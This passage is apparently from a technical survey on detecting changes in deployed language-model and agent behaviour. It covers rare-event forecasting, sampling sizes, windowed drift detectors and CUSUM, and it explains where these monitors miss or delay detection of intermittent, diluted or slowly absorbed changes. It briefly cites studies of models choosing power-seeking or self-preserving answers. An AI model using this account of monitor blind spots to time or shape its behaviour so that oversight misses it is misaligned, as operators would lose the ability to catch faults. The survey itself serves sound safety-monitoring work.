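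Naagarajan and Streif (2026) describe the same problem in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their detector looks for silent failures, which are runs where an agent leaves a task unfinished without any error message. When set to flag 10% of successful runs, it caught 63% of the failures. If 5% of runs failed in deployment, a quarter of the runs it flagged would be real failures, and if 1% failed, only 6% would be. A stricter threshold that flags 5% of successful runs raises these shares to 38% and 10%, but catches only 58% of the failures. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first, but not to replace the review.

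An operator can detect a rise in the total number of flags without knowing which ones are real, so a low share of real flags does not prevent detection. With the better judge, a change affecting 1% of outputs raises the total from 5 flags a day to between 9 and 10. The low share makes it harder to find the cause afterwards, when someone has to read the flagged outputs.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

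Some behaviours are so rare that an operator who grades a small sample of outputs would probably miss them, even with a perfect judge. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could then occur thousands of times daily. An operator who grades 500 outputs a day would wait 2,000 days on average to see it once. Estimating a behaviour's probability takes more samples than seeing it once. For a probability around one in 100,000, Liu, Didier and colleagues estimate that about a million samples are needed, which would contain only about ten occurrences.

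*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict rare behaviours from a much smaller test. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that repeating the query produces the behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the behaviour occurred. A query that has not yet caused a failure can still have a measurable probability of causing one, and the highest of these probabilities indicate how close the model is to failing.

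The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The forecaster fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecaster therefore predicts that one query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least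 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used a language model to write the queries and tried them on versions of Claude. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

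Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute without sampling, but a real failure can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per query and checked whether the answers contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also forecast whether unusual system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

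The largest deployment in these tests was at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, far short of billions of queries. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest using it for monitoring, by tracking the highest elicitation probability to measure how close a model is to failure. That could show a large change in rare behaviour after an update, but it would be a poor way to detect a doubling because the method's errors often reach a factor of ten.

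In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. They suggest that underestimation could occur because the true curve bends upwards beyond the tested range, or because deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test lacks.

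The second cause follows from the formula for missing a mark. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were an especially effective kind of attack, and the evaluation set held 44 prompts. A set that size has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the fitted line describes only weaker ones. Their remedy is to train the model until its worst failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in that experiment and about 3 on the toxic prompts. The method requires retraining the model, and they tested it on models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

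Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to measure elicitation probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much harmful behaviour a single answer per question can miss. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful questions, but when the model answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

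To avoid so many attempts, they alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model $q_{\text{alt}}$ produces $k$ answers $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q_{\text{alt}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability of an answer, and $h$ is 1 if the judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model produces 1,000 times as readily as the original thus counts for one thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Direct sampling would find no harmful answer at all in about 95% of samples of that size. The comparison values came from only 10,000 direct attempts per question, which is too few to check estimates much below one in 10,000.

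Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording can change a probability by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, the most effective of 25 rewordings of one question raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk. Their estimates predicted the worst case among unseen questions, but this was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen set was only about twice the size of the tested one.

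*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a circularity in methods that learn where to search for a rare event. The scoring model that guides the search needs examples of the event, but ordinary sampling yields only one per $1/\mu$ attempts, where $\mu$ is the event's probability. Liu and colleagues avoid this by sampling only from the original model. Their method pauses the model partway through its answers, groups the partial answers by signals from the model's internal state, and uses more of the remaining attempts on promising groups. Each partial answer carries a weight that keeps the final estimate unbiased, so poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise.

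Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models with one to four layers. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as exactly zero, which is as misleading as treating a clean sample as proof of safety. Another method tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, and it scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily. All of these methods, like that of Angell and colleagues, need access to the model's weights or internal states, so a business that uses a model through an API cannot apply them.

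## How minimum observation windows and confirmation rules add delay

The sample sizes given so far apply to a detector that can raise an alarm as soon as it has enough evidence. Most detectors also have a waiting period, to prevent false alarms from chance fluctuations in small samples. A few extra days make little difference when a change takes months to detect, but much more when the change is large enough to detect quickly and ends, or does its harm, before the waiting period is over.

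### Adding up the waiting periods

A detector that starts without any data first collects a baseline of $B$ outputs. It then fills its observation window, which takes another $W$. Some detectors add a warm-up of $M$ outputs, during which they may not raise an alarm. Many check for a change only once every $c$ outputs, and some require $k$ alarming checks in a row. If these periods follow one another, the earliest possible alarm comes after

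$$t_{\min} = B + W + M + (k-1)\,c$$

outputs, plus up to $c-1$ more if the waiting periods end between two checks.

Suppose the example service has a 30-day baseline, a 7-day window and a 3-day warm-up. It checks once a day and requires three alarming checks in a row. The earliest alarm comes at the end of day 42 (30 + 7 + 3 + 2), after 21,000 graded outputs. The same wait applies after every reset, so an operator who builds a new baseline for each monthly model update would never receive an alarm. Anthropic's six faults of 2025 and 2026 lasted between 4 and 34 days, so this detector would have missed any that began just after a reset. A change that begins while the detector is collecting its baseline is even harder to find, because the baseline then includes the changed behaviour.

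Stored data can shorten a detector's warm-up wait. In an example for the drift-detection library Frouros, the detector completes its warm-up on reference data and starts checking for drift with the first new observation. An operator could similarly run stored prompts through a new model version before release, as long as those prompts resembled the live traffic.

### How a window mixes old and new behaviour

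Once a detector is running, the baseline and warm-up no longer add delay, but the window still does. A sliding window contains only old behaviour just before the onset. After $j$ further outputs, it contains $j$ new ones and $W-j$ old ones, so its expected average is

$$\mu_{\text{old}} - \frac{j}{W}\,\varepsilon d \qquad (j \le W)$$

The measured change therefore grows gradually even when the actual change is sudden. In the example service, with an affected share of 10%, the average fall measured over a 7-day window is 0.6 points after one day, 2.3 after four and the full 4 only after seven.

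In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) measured this dilution in panels of three language models that discuss a question before answering. They used labelled questions to estimate each model's confusion matrix, which records how often the model supports each answer when a given answer is correct. Their drift test compares the matrices from two periods. Two of the three models began to argue against the correct answer partway through the later period.

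The drift score was 0.358 when the change filled the whole window, 0.074 when it filled a fifth and 0.036 when it filled a tenth. Two windows without any change gave a score of 0.033. A change filling a tenth of the window was therefore practically indistinguishable from noise, even though it had turned most of the panel against the truth. The scores are almost exactly proportional to the share of the window that the change filled, as expected of an average.

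### Long and short windows

A longer window averages out more noise, so it can trigger an alarm on a smaller drop without raising more false alarms. But it also retains results from before the change for longer, so the measured drop takes longer to reach its full size. The table compares three windows for the example service. Each detector raises an alarm when the pass rate falls three standard errors below a known baseline, which happens by chance in 0.13% of checks.

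| Window | Fall needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm per check, 1% affected | Chance of an alarm per check, 10% affected | First daily check when the average fall at 10% is large enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.4 points | 0.3% | 24% | Never |
| 7 days | 2.0 points | 0.8% | 99.7% | Day 4 |
| 30 days | 1.0 point | 3.9% | Nearly 100% | Day 8 |

The chances in the table apply once the window contains only new behaviour. At an affected share of 10%, the 7-day window is a good compromise, because the one-day window detects the change only on an unusually bad day and the 30-day window takes twice as long to show a large enough fall. At 1%, even the 30-day window would usually miss the change on any one check, so small lasting changes need longer windows. If the change affects every output, the average fall is large enough on the first day in all three windows, so the 30-day window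 has no advantage.

Long windows also respond slowly to repairs. If the 10% change lasts 30 days, the 30-day window will keep the alarm on for about three weeks after the operator fixes the fault. The lingering alarm may also hide a second fault during that time. A short burst can end before a long window has registered much of it.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

A confirmation rule ignores isolated alarms. This works well when a real change persists and chance fluctuations do not, but an intermittent change also comes and goes. Suppose that each window has an independent probability $q$ of containing the change, and that the detector flags exactly those windows. A given set of three consecutive windows satisfies a three-in-a-row rule with probability

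$$q \times q \times q = q^3$$

This is 73% when $q$ is 90%, but 12.5% when $q$ is 50% and only 0.1% when $q$ is 10%. The average number of windows before the first run of $k$ alarms is

$$\frac{1-q^k}{(1-q)\,q^k}$$

If each window independently has a probability $q$ of raising an alarm after the behaviour changes, a rule that requires three alarms in a row takes an average of 14 windows to confirm the change at $q = 50\%$, compared with two if a single alarm is enough. At $q = 10\%$, the averages are 1,110 windows and ten.

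Confirmation adds delay but removes nearly all false alarms. For a daily test with a 1% chance of a false alarm, requiring three alarms in a row extends the average time to a false alarm from 100 days to about a million. The operator can therefore use a much lower threshold for each check, and a fair comparison with a single-alarm rule has to account for this. In the example service with one-day windows, a single alarm at three standard errors and three consecutive alarms at 1.2 standard errors both give one false alarm about every 740 days.

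| Days on which a 10% change is active | Average delay, single alarm | Average delay, three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 4.2 days | 4.4 days |
| Half of all days, at random | 8.4 days | 16 days |
| One day in five, at random | 21 days | 76 days |

At equal false-alarm rates, a confirmation rule adds almost no delay in detecting a lasting change, but it nearly doubles the delay when the change is active on half of all days and more than triples it when the change is active on one day in five.

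These figures assume that each check uses new data. A 7-day window that moves forward one day at a time reuses six days of data at each check, so one very bad day can cause several alarms in a row. Requiring three consecutive alarms then adds two days of delay but reduces false alarms by much less than calculated.

### Minimum samples in five common detectors

Standard software includes several detectors from research on concept drift, most of them designed to monitor the errors of a predictive model. In the example service, a failing grade takes the place of an error.

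The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the failure rate $p_i$ over all $i$ observations since its last reset, together with the standard deviation $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. The software library Menelaus documents its rule. DDM stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from its best period so far, and reports drift when

$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3\,s_{\min}$$

DDM issues a warning when the multiplier is 2. *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020), which introduced the detector KSWIN, ran DDM with a minimum of 30 observations and a multiplier of 3. Without a minimum, a few passes at the start would set both stored values to zero, and the first failure would cause an alarm.

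DDM can react quickly early in a stream. In a simulation described in GitHub's *Concept Drift Detection with DDM*, the error rate rose from about 10% to 30% after 100 observations, and DDM raised an alarm 15 observations later. But because DDM averages over everything since its last reset, it becomes slower as old data accumulate. Ignoring random variation, it would need about six days to detect a 10% affected share in the example service after 30 normal days, but about 18 days after a normal year. *Implicit Concept Drift Detection for Multi-label Data Streams* (2022) describes a later variant, RDDM, which recalculates DDM's statistics to deal with the accumulation of old data.

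The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the distance between consecutive errors, which shrinks as errors become more common. It conventionally waits for 30 errors so that it does not average only a few distances. This takes about 150 outputs in the example service, where 20% of outputs normally fail. With a specialised judge that flags only 1% of normal outputs, it would take about 3,000 outputs, or six days.

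KSWIN compares recent values with older ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Common implementations keep 100 observations and compare the newest 30 with 30 drawn from the older 70, at a significance level of 0.5%. These settings suit continuous scores better than pass-or-fail grades. With pass-or-fail grades, KSWIN raises an alarm only if the number of failures in the two groups of 30 differs by at least 14. In the example service, even a change affecting every output would add only 12 failures on average.

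| Detector | Usual minimum | What the minimum protects against | Time at 500 grades a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 30 observations | An unreliable error rate and standard deviation | 1.4 hours |
| EDDM | 30 errors | An average based on very few gaps | 7 hours |
| Page–Hinkley, which accumulates departures from a running mean | 30 observations | A running mean that has not settled | 1.4 hours |
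| ADWIN | 10 observations, at least 5 in each part; a check every 32 | Noisy averages; the interval saves computation | 1.5 hours |
| KSWIN | 100 observations | Too little data to compare two distributions | 5 hours |

These waits are short because the detectors receive individual grades. If the operator instead enters one pass rate per day, DDM and Page–Hinkley wait 30 days, ADWIN makes its first check after 32, and KSWIN waits 100. The operator should therefore convert default settings into days before using them.

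### ADWIN's adaptive window

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids a fixed choice between long and short windows. Bifet and Gavaldà published it in 2007. Its window grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change, in the following steps:

1. ADWIN adds each new observation to the window. To save memory, it stores summaries of groups of observations, with larger groups for older data.
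2. At each check, it considers different ways to split the window into an older part with $n_0$ observations and a newer part with $n_1$.
3. For each split, it compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold $h$.
4. If a difference reaches $h$, ADWIN reports a change and removes the oldest data. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

The usual version of the threshold is

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n_h}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}} + \frac{2}{3n_h}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}, \qquad \frac{1}{n_h} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}$$

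where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the window and $\delta' = \delta/\ln(n_0+n_1)$. The operator sets $\delta$, and a smaller value makes false alarms rarer. The threshold is high when either part is small, so a few unusual outputs at the end of the window rarely cause an alarm.

In the example service, after 30 normal days and with $\delta = 0.002$, a change that affects every output exceeds the threshold $h$ on average after about 45 outputs. If the change affects 10% of outputs, this takes about 2,500 outputs, or five days. If it affects 1%, the average fall of 0.4 points never exceeds the threshold, because $h$ cannot drop below about 1.4 points with only 15,000 older outputs.

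Default settings differ between software packages. Frouros' *ADWINConfig* uses $\delta = 0.002$, checks for drift every 32 observations and requires at least 5 observations in each part. The R package heimdall uses $\delta = 0.00002$, which would lengthen the five-day delay in the example to about eight days. Another implementation, documented on Docs.rs, requires at least 16 observations in each part because smaller samples are too noisy to distinguish drift from chance.

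An example for the software library CapyMOA shows the effect of the check interval. The data jump from values of 0 and 1 to values between 4 and 7, an obvious change, but ADWIN doesn't report it until the 25th changed value. That value is the 1,024th in the stream, a multiple of the 32-value check interval.

Comparative studies disagree about which detector works best. *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?* (2024) found that KSWIN correctly detected 93% of sudden changes and 57% of gradual ones, while DDM, EDDM and Page–Hinkley stayed below 10%. But *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) ranked DDM and Page–Hinkley among the strong performers. EDDM had the shortest delay there, but practically all its alarms were false (0% precision). KSWIN's own paper reports that KSWIN had the most true alarms and the most false ones.

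*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) found that ADWIN was fast but prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page–Hinkley were slower but more conservative. It measured delay only for the changes each detector found, so a detector that misses difficult changes can appear fast. Detector rankings conflict, which suggests that the data and settings matter at least as much as the choice of detector.

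### Baselines that adapt to the change

Delay matters more with a rolling baseline, because the baseline gradually absorbs a lasting change. With a 7-day window and a 30-day rolling baseline, the difference between them caused by a 10% affected share reaches 4 points on day 7, then falls to 2 by day 22 and to zero by day 37. A confirmation rule or an infrequent check can therefore postpone the decision until the difference is already shrinking.

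Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that gradually changed its choice of tools. From step 50 of a 300-step run, the share of low-risk tools fell steadily from 75% towards 15%. One detector compared the agent's recent choices with its own history. The detector's score peaked at 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by the end, although the agent's behaviour was still moving away from its starting point. Fernandez attributes the drop in the score to the changed behaviour entering the baseline.

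A second detector used a baseline frozen after the first 50 steps. Its score kept growing, but it passed the alarm threshold of 0.20 only at step 256, more than 200 steps after the onset. These figures are limited evidence because they come from one simulated run. The frozen detector also scored 0.15 on normal behaviour, not far below its threshold, and Fernandez does not report its false-alarm rate over many normal runs. A detector with a frozen baseline also counts every legitimate change in the traffic as drift, so the operator has to decide when to replace the baseline.

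### A monitor for 100-turn dialogues

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether standard detectors could warn of declining accuracy within a single conversation. Each dialogue had 100 turns and dealt with a task such as keeping a budget or tracking warehouse stock. Every turn changed some of the figures and asked a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each completed 30 dialogues. In 18 of these, question difficulty changed on a fixed schedule, starting at turn 34 or 51. The other 12 kept difficulty constant to measure false alarms.

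When the models received the full conversation at each turn, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. This happened even when the questions stayed easy, and the decline began before a detector could establish a baseline. Accuracy also fell in the dialogues meant to represent normal operation, and in most configurations no accuracy threshold kept false alarms to the 5% target. Detectors that monitored other qualities of the answers caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns. One of those qualities, the similarity between repeated answers, rose slightly as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply.

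In another version of the experiment, a program replaced the conversation history with an exact summary of the current figures. Accuracy stayed much higher and varied with the difficulty of the questions, so the scheduled changes were the only ones left to detect. The monitor averaged the last 20 turns and discarded the first 20 of those averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40.

The first change came at turn 34, but the monitor could not react for six turns because its first usable average came at turn 40. That average covered turns 21 to 40, and only 7 of those 20 turns came after the change. The average did not consist entirely of new behaviour until turn 53.

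Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. CUSUM, a detector that accumulates small departures, detected the change in accuracy within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on the coherence of the models' reasoning signalled a change in 11 of the 18 Llama dialogues and 16 of the 18 Gemma dialogues. However, it also signalled a change in 6 of the 12 Llama dialogues that had no scheduled change, and in 3 of the 12 such dialogues with Gemma.

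Şenol later removed the waiting period to see how much it contributed, and applied CUSUM to individual turns, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. In simulated streams, this version detected a 30-point fall within three turns 45% of the time and a 50-point fall nearly always. The original monitor could not have detected either within three turns. In the real dialogues, the new version detected 13 to 15 of the 18 accuracy changes for each model. It raised no false alarms in the 12 unchanged dialogues from GPT-4o-mini, the model used to set its threshold, but raised 3 in Llama's 12.

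A deployed system usually has no answer key for computing accuracy. When the faster version monitored coherence, which needs no answer key, it detected only 5 to 8 of the 18 changes. Removing the waiting period therefore helped only when the monitored metric reflected the change.

Short conversations also contain too little data. A window that covers $W$ turns in each of $m$ dialogues holds $mW$ answers. Solving the earlier sample-size formula for the size of the fall, again with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, gives the smallest fall that a single test can detect:

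$$\Delta = \frac{1.6449\,\sigma_0 + 0.8416\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the fall. Şenol calculated this limit for a starting accuracy of 80% and a 20-turn window. The table also gives a stricter limit that allows for 67 checks, and the results of simulations with the actual detectors.

| Dialogues combined | One check | 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
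|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | about 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points, so a single dialogue rarely contained enough evidence. Combining dialogues is a better remedy than waiting because it adds data without lengthening the window. When Şenol combined six dialogues at a time, CUSUM detected all three kinds of scheduled change with both Llama and Gemma. Each model had only two combined streams without a change, and CUSUM raised a false alarm on one of Gemma's. It raised none on Llama's, but two streams are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

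### Failure before detection

Sometimes harm occurs before the detector has enough data. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied this with AI agents controlling four kinds of simulated walking robot. A separate model predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and the detectors looked for unusually large prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the robot's velocity readings.

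The clearest case was Hopper, a one-legged robot. At one drift intensity, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong estimates that at moderate intensities, detectors needed about 50 steps of data after the onset, while the robot fell within about 30. Hopper fell in about half of all runs even with almost no drift. The effect was weaker in a two-legged robot and absent in the two most stable robots.

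Hong's main detector used a confirmation rule that required the error to stay above a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, between 1 and 20. His fitted curves imply that raising this number from 3 to 20 makes the smallest detectable drift about 1.5 times as large for the HalfCheetah robot and 2.3 times as large for the Hopper robot. Requiring only one step removed the wait but caused many false alarms.

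None of the detectors found a periodic error that rose and fell around zero. The experiment does not fully support Hong's conclusion that such drift is fundamentally invisible to this kind of monitoring because its positive and negative parts cancel out. The periodic error never exceeded 0.5, while a growing error with an intensity setting of 0.001 reached 0.7 by the end of a run, so the periodic drift may have been too small to detect. The detectors also used squared prediction errors, which cannot cancel out because they are never negative.

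Hong recommends that other agents or supervisory systems monitor fragile agents, but did not test this. An outside monitor would help only if it had an earlier signal, because otherwise it would need the same 50 steps of data.

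## Detectors that accumulate evidence

A sliding window discards each grade after a fixed time, even when older grades support the same conclusion as newer ones. An operator can instead keep a running total of the evidence, so that many small departures from normal eventually add up to an alarm. The difficulty is that the total is checked constantly, and each check is another chance for a false alarm.

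### Why repeated tests inflate false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once. Suppose the operator of the example service runs it every evening on all the grades collected so far, and raises an alarm when the pass rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 80%. In normal operation, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25% within 20 evenings and 32% within 50. It keeps rising towards 100%, because the pass rate fluctuates randomly and each evening's test is another chance for a false alarm.

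*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect on streams of grades from a language-model judge. A rolling version of the ordinary test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. The sample sizes calculated earlier, such as 124 days for a 1% affected share, assume a single test at the end. An operator who tests every day needs a threshold that accounts for repeated testing.

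### Building a CUSUM

Ewan Page of the University of Cambridge published the best-known solution, CUSUM (cumulative sum), in 1954. It starts from two descriptions of the outputs, one for normal operation and one for the change the operator wants to find. In the example service, 20% of outputs normally fail, and 24% fail when the affected share is 10%.

Each grade $x$ receives a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the grade is more probable after the change than before it:

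$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

A failure scores $\log(0.24/0.20) = +0.182$ and a pass scores $\log(0.76/0.80) = -0.051$. The detector adds up the scores but never lets the sum fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $b$:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)), \qquad \text{alarm when } W_n \ge b$$

Eight grades show how the sum moves:

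| Output | Grade | Score | Sum $W_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | −0.051 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | Fail | +0.182 | 0.182 |
| 3 | Pass | −0.051 | 0.131 |
| 4 | Pass | −0.051 | 0.080 |
| 5 | Pass | −0.051 | 0.028 |
| 6 | Pass | −0.051 | 0 (reset) |
| 7 | Fail | +0.182 | 0.182 |
| 8 | Fail | +0.182 | 0.365 |

One failure raises the sum by about as much as 3.6 passes lower it. In normal operation there are four passes for each failure, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change there are only about 3.2 passes for each failure, so the sum rises by an average of 0.005 per output.

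Without the reset, the sum would fall to about −69 during 30 normal days, and after a real change it would first have to climb back to zero. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) describes CUSUM as a series of tests, with a new one starting whenever the sum reaches zero. Baron and Malov (2025) point out in *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* that the same arithmetic describes a queue. Arrivals lengthen the queue and service shortens it, but its length cannot fall below zero.

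### The Page–Hinkley test

The Page–Hinkley test, one of the five standard detectors compared earlier, is a close relative of CUSUM. It needs no model of the changed behaviour. With $x_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a pass, it sums each grade's departure from the running mean $\bar{x}_i$, less a small tolerance $\kappa$:

$$m_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x}_i - \kappa), \qquad \text{alarm when } m_n - \min_{k \le n} m_k \ge \lambda$$

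Subtracting the lowest value so far has the same effect as resetting at zero. For pass-or-fail grades, the two detectors differ only in scale as long as the running mean stays at the normal rate. The CUSUM scores above equal $0.234 \times (x - 0.22)$, which corresponds to a mean of 0.20 and a tolerance of 0.02.

But the running mean rises after the change, because it also includes the grades that follow. With a 10% affected share, the alarm usually comes before this matters. With a 1% share, the failure rate after the change is 20.4% and a suitable tolerance is 0.2 percentage points. After 30 normal days and 30 changed ones, the running mean has reached 20.2%. The mean plus the tolerance then equals the failure rate, so the detector's accumulated sum stops growing.

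*Who Drifted* also tested a Page–Hinkley detector with a threshold calibrated on normal data. It raised false alarms in 8% of unchanged streams on the first dataset and 3% on the second, but it detected a subtle increase in the judge's leniency in only 8% and 40% of streams, respectively.

### What the optimality results guarantee

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM is hard to beat. His measure is the worst-case delay: the average delay for the least favourable onset, after the least favourable sequence of earlier grades. Let γ now stand for the average run length, the mean number of outputs before a false alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, restates his result. As γ grows, the smallest worst-case delay that any detector can achieve approaches

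$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I}, \qquad I = \sum_x P_{\text{after}}(x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

and CUSUM attains it. The quantity $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It equals the average score per output after the change, so the formula divides the height the sum must reach by the speed at which it climbs.

George Moustakides proved the stronger result in 1986 that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay among all detectors with the same average run length, for any run length and not only very long ones (*Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, 2012).

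Both results assume independent grades, a lasting change, and full knowledge of the grade distributions before and after the change. An operator usually knows the first distribution fairly well but can only guess the second. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) replaces the unknown values with estimates from a short window of recent data, and proves that this adds little to the detection delay when γ is very large. Such an estimate would be mostly noise for a fall of 0.4 points, so the method suits larger changes.

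### How dilution lengthens the delay

For a small shift in an average, the divergence is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{(\varepsilon d)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

In the example service, the effect per affected output $d$ and the standard deviation σ are both 0.4, so $I$ is about 0.005 when 10% of outputs are affected and 0.00005 when 1% are. The evidence per output shrinks with the square of the affected share.

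Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per 100 days, which makes γ 50,000 outputs and log γ about 10.8. At an affected share of 10%, Lorden's formula gives a delay of 2,160 outputs, or 4.3 days. At 1% it gives 433 days, which is impossible because the detector raises an alarm by chance every 100 days on average, and a real change can only bring the alarm forward.

The formula fails here because it describes the limit where false alarms are very rare. It amounts to setting the threshold $b$ at log γ, which is far stricter than necessary. At that threshold, a CUSUM tuned to a 1% share would raise a false alarm about once in 5,500 years.

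A better approximation treats the sum as Brownian motion, a continuous random movement. The calculations of Chronopoulou and Fellouris (2011), in *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes*, lead to two formulas:

$$\gamma = \frac{e^{b} - b - 1}{I}, \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{e^{-b} + b - 1}{I}$$

The operator finds $b$ from the first and puts it into the second. At a 10% affected share, $b$ is 5.55 and the average delay is 910 outputs, or just under two days. At 1%, $b$ is 1.64 and the average delay is 33 days. These averages are for the worst case, in which the sum is at zero when the change begins.

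| Affected share | $I$ | Lorden's formula, one false alarm per 100 days | Brownian formulas, one per 100 days | Brownian formulas, one per ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 4.3 days | 1.8 days | 3.2 days |
| 1% | 0.00005 | 433 days | 33 days | 143 days |
| 0.1% | 0.0000005 | 118 years | 87 days | 4.8 years |

Making false alarms 36 times rarer adds 1.5 days to the detection delay when the affected share is 10%, but 110 days when it is 1%.

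At an equal false-alarm rate, accumulating evidence detects a change faster than testing each day separately. The one-day windows described earlier need 4.2 days on average to detect the 10% change, with one false alarm every 740 days. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate needs about 2.6 days. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* explains that a test using only the latest batch has the best chance of raising an alarm at the moment of the change, but loses the information in earlier batches.

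That survey also plots one simulated run in which the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the same relative size as the 10% change. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised an alarm 60 observations after the shift. The delay was short by chance, since the Brownian formulas give an average of about 230 observations at that threshold. They also give a false alarm every 880 observations, which is less than two days of grading in the example service.

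The formulas can be adapted to estimate how much longer detection takes when a CUSUM is tuned to the wrong affected share. With one false alarm per 100 days, a CUSUM tuned to a 10% share takes about 49 days to detect a 1% share, compared with 33 days for one tuned to 1%. A CUSUM tuned to 1% takes 3.3 days to detect a 10% share, compared with 1.8 days for one tuned to 10%. An operator who is unsure which share to expect could run both, with higher thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate the same.

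### What an alarm is worth

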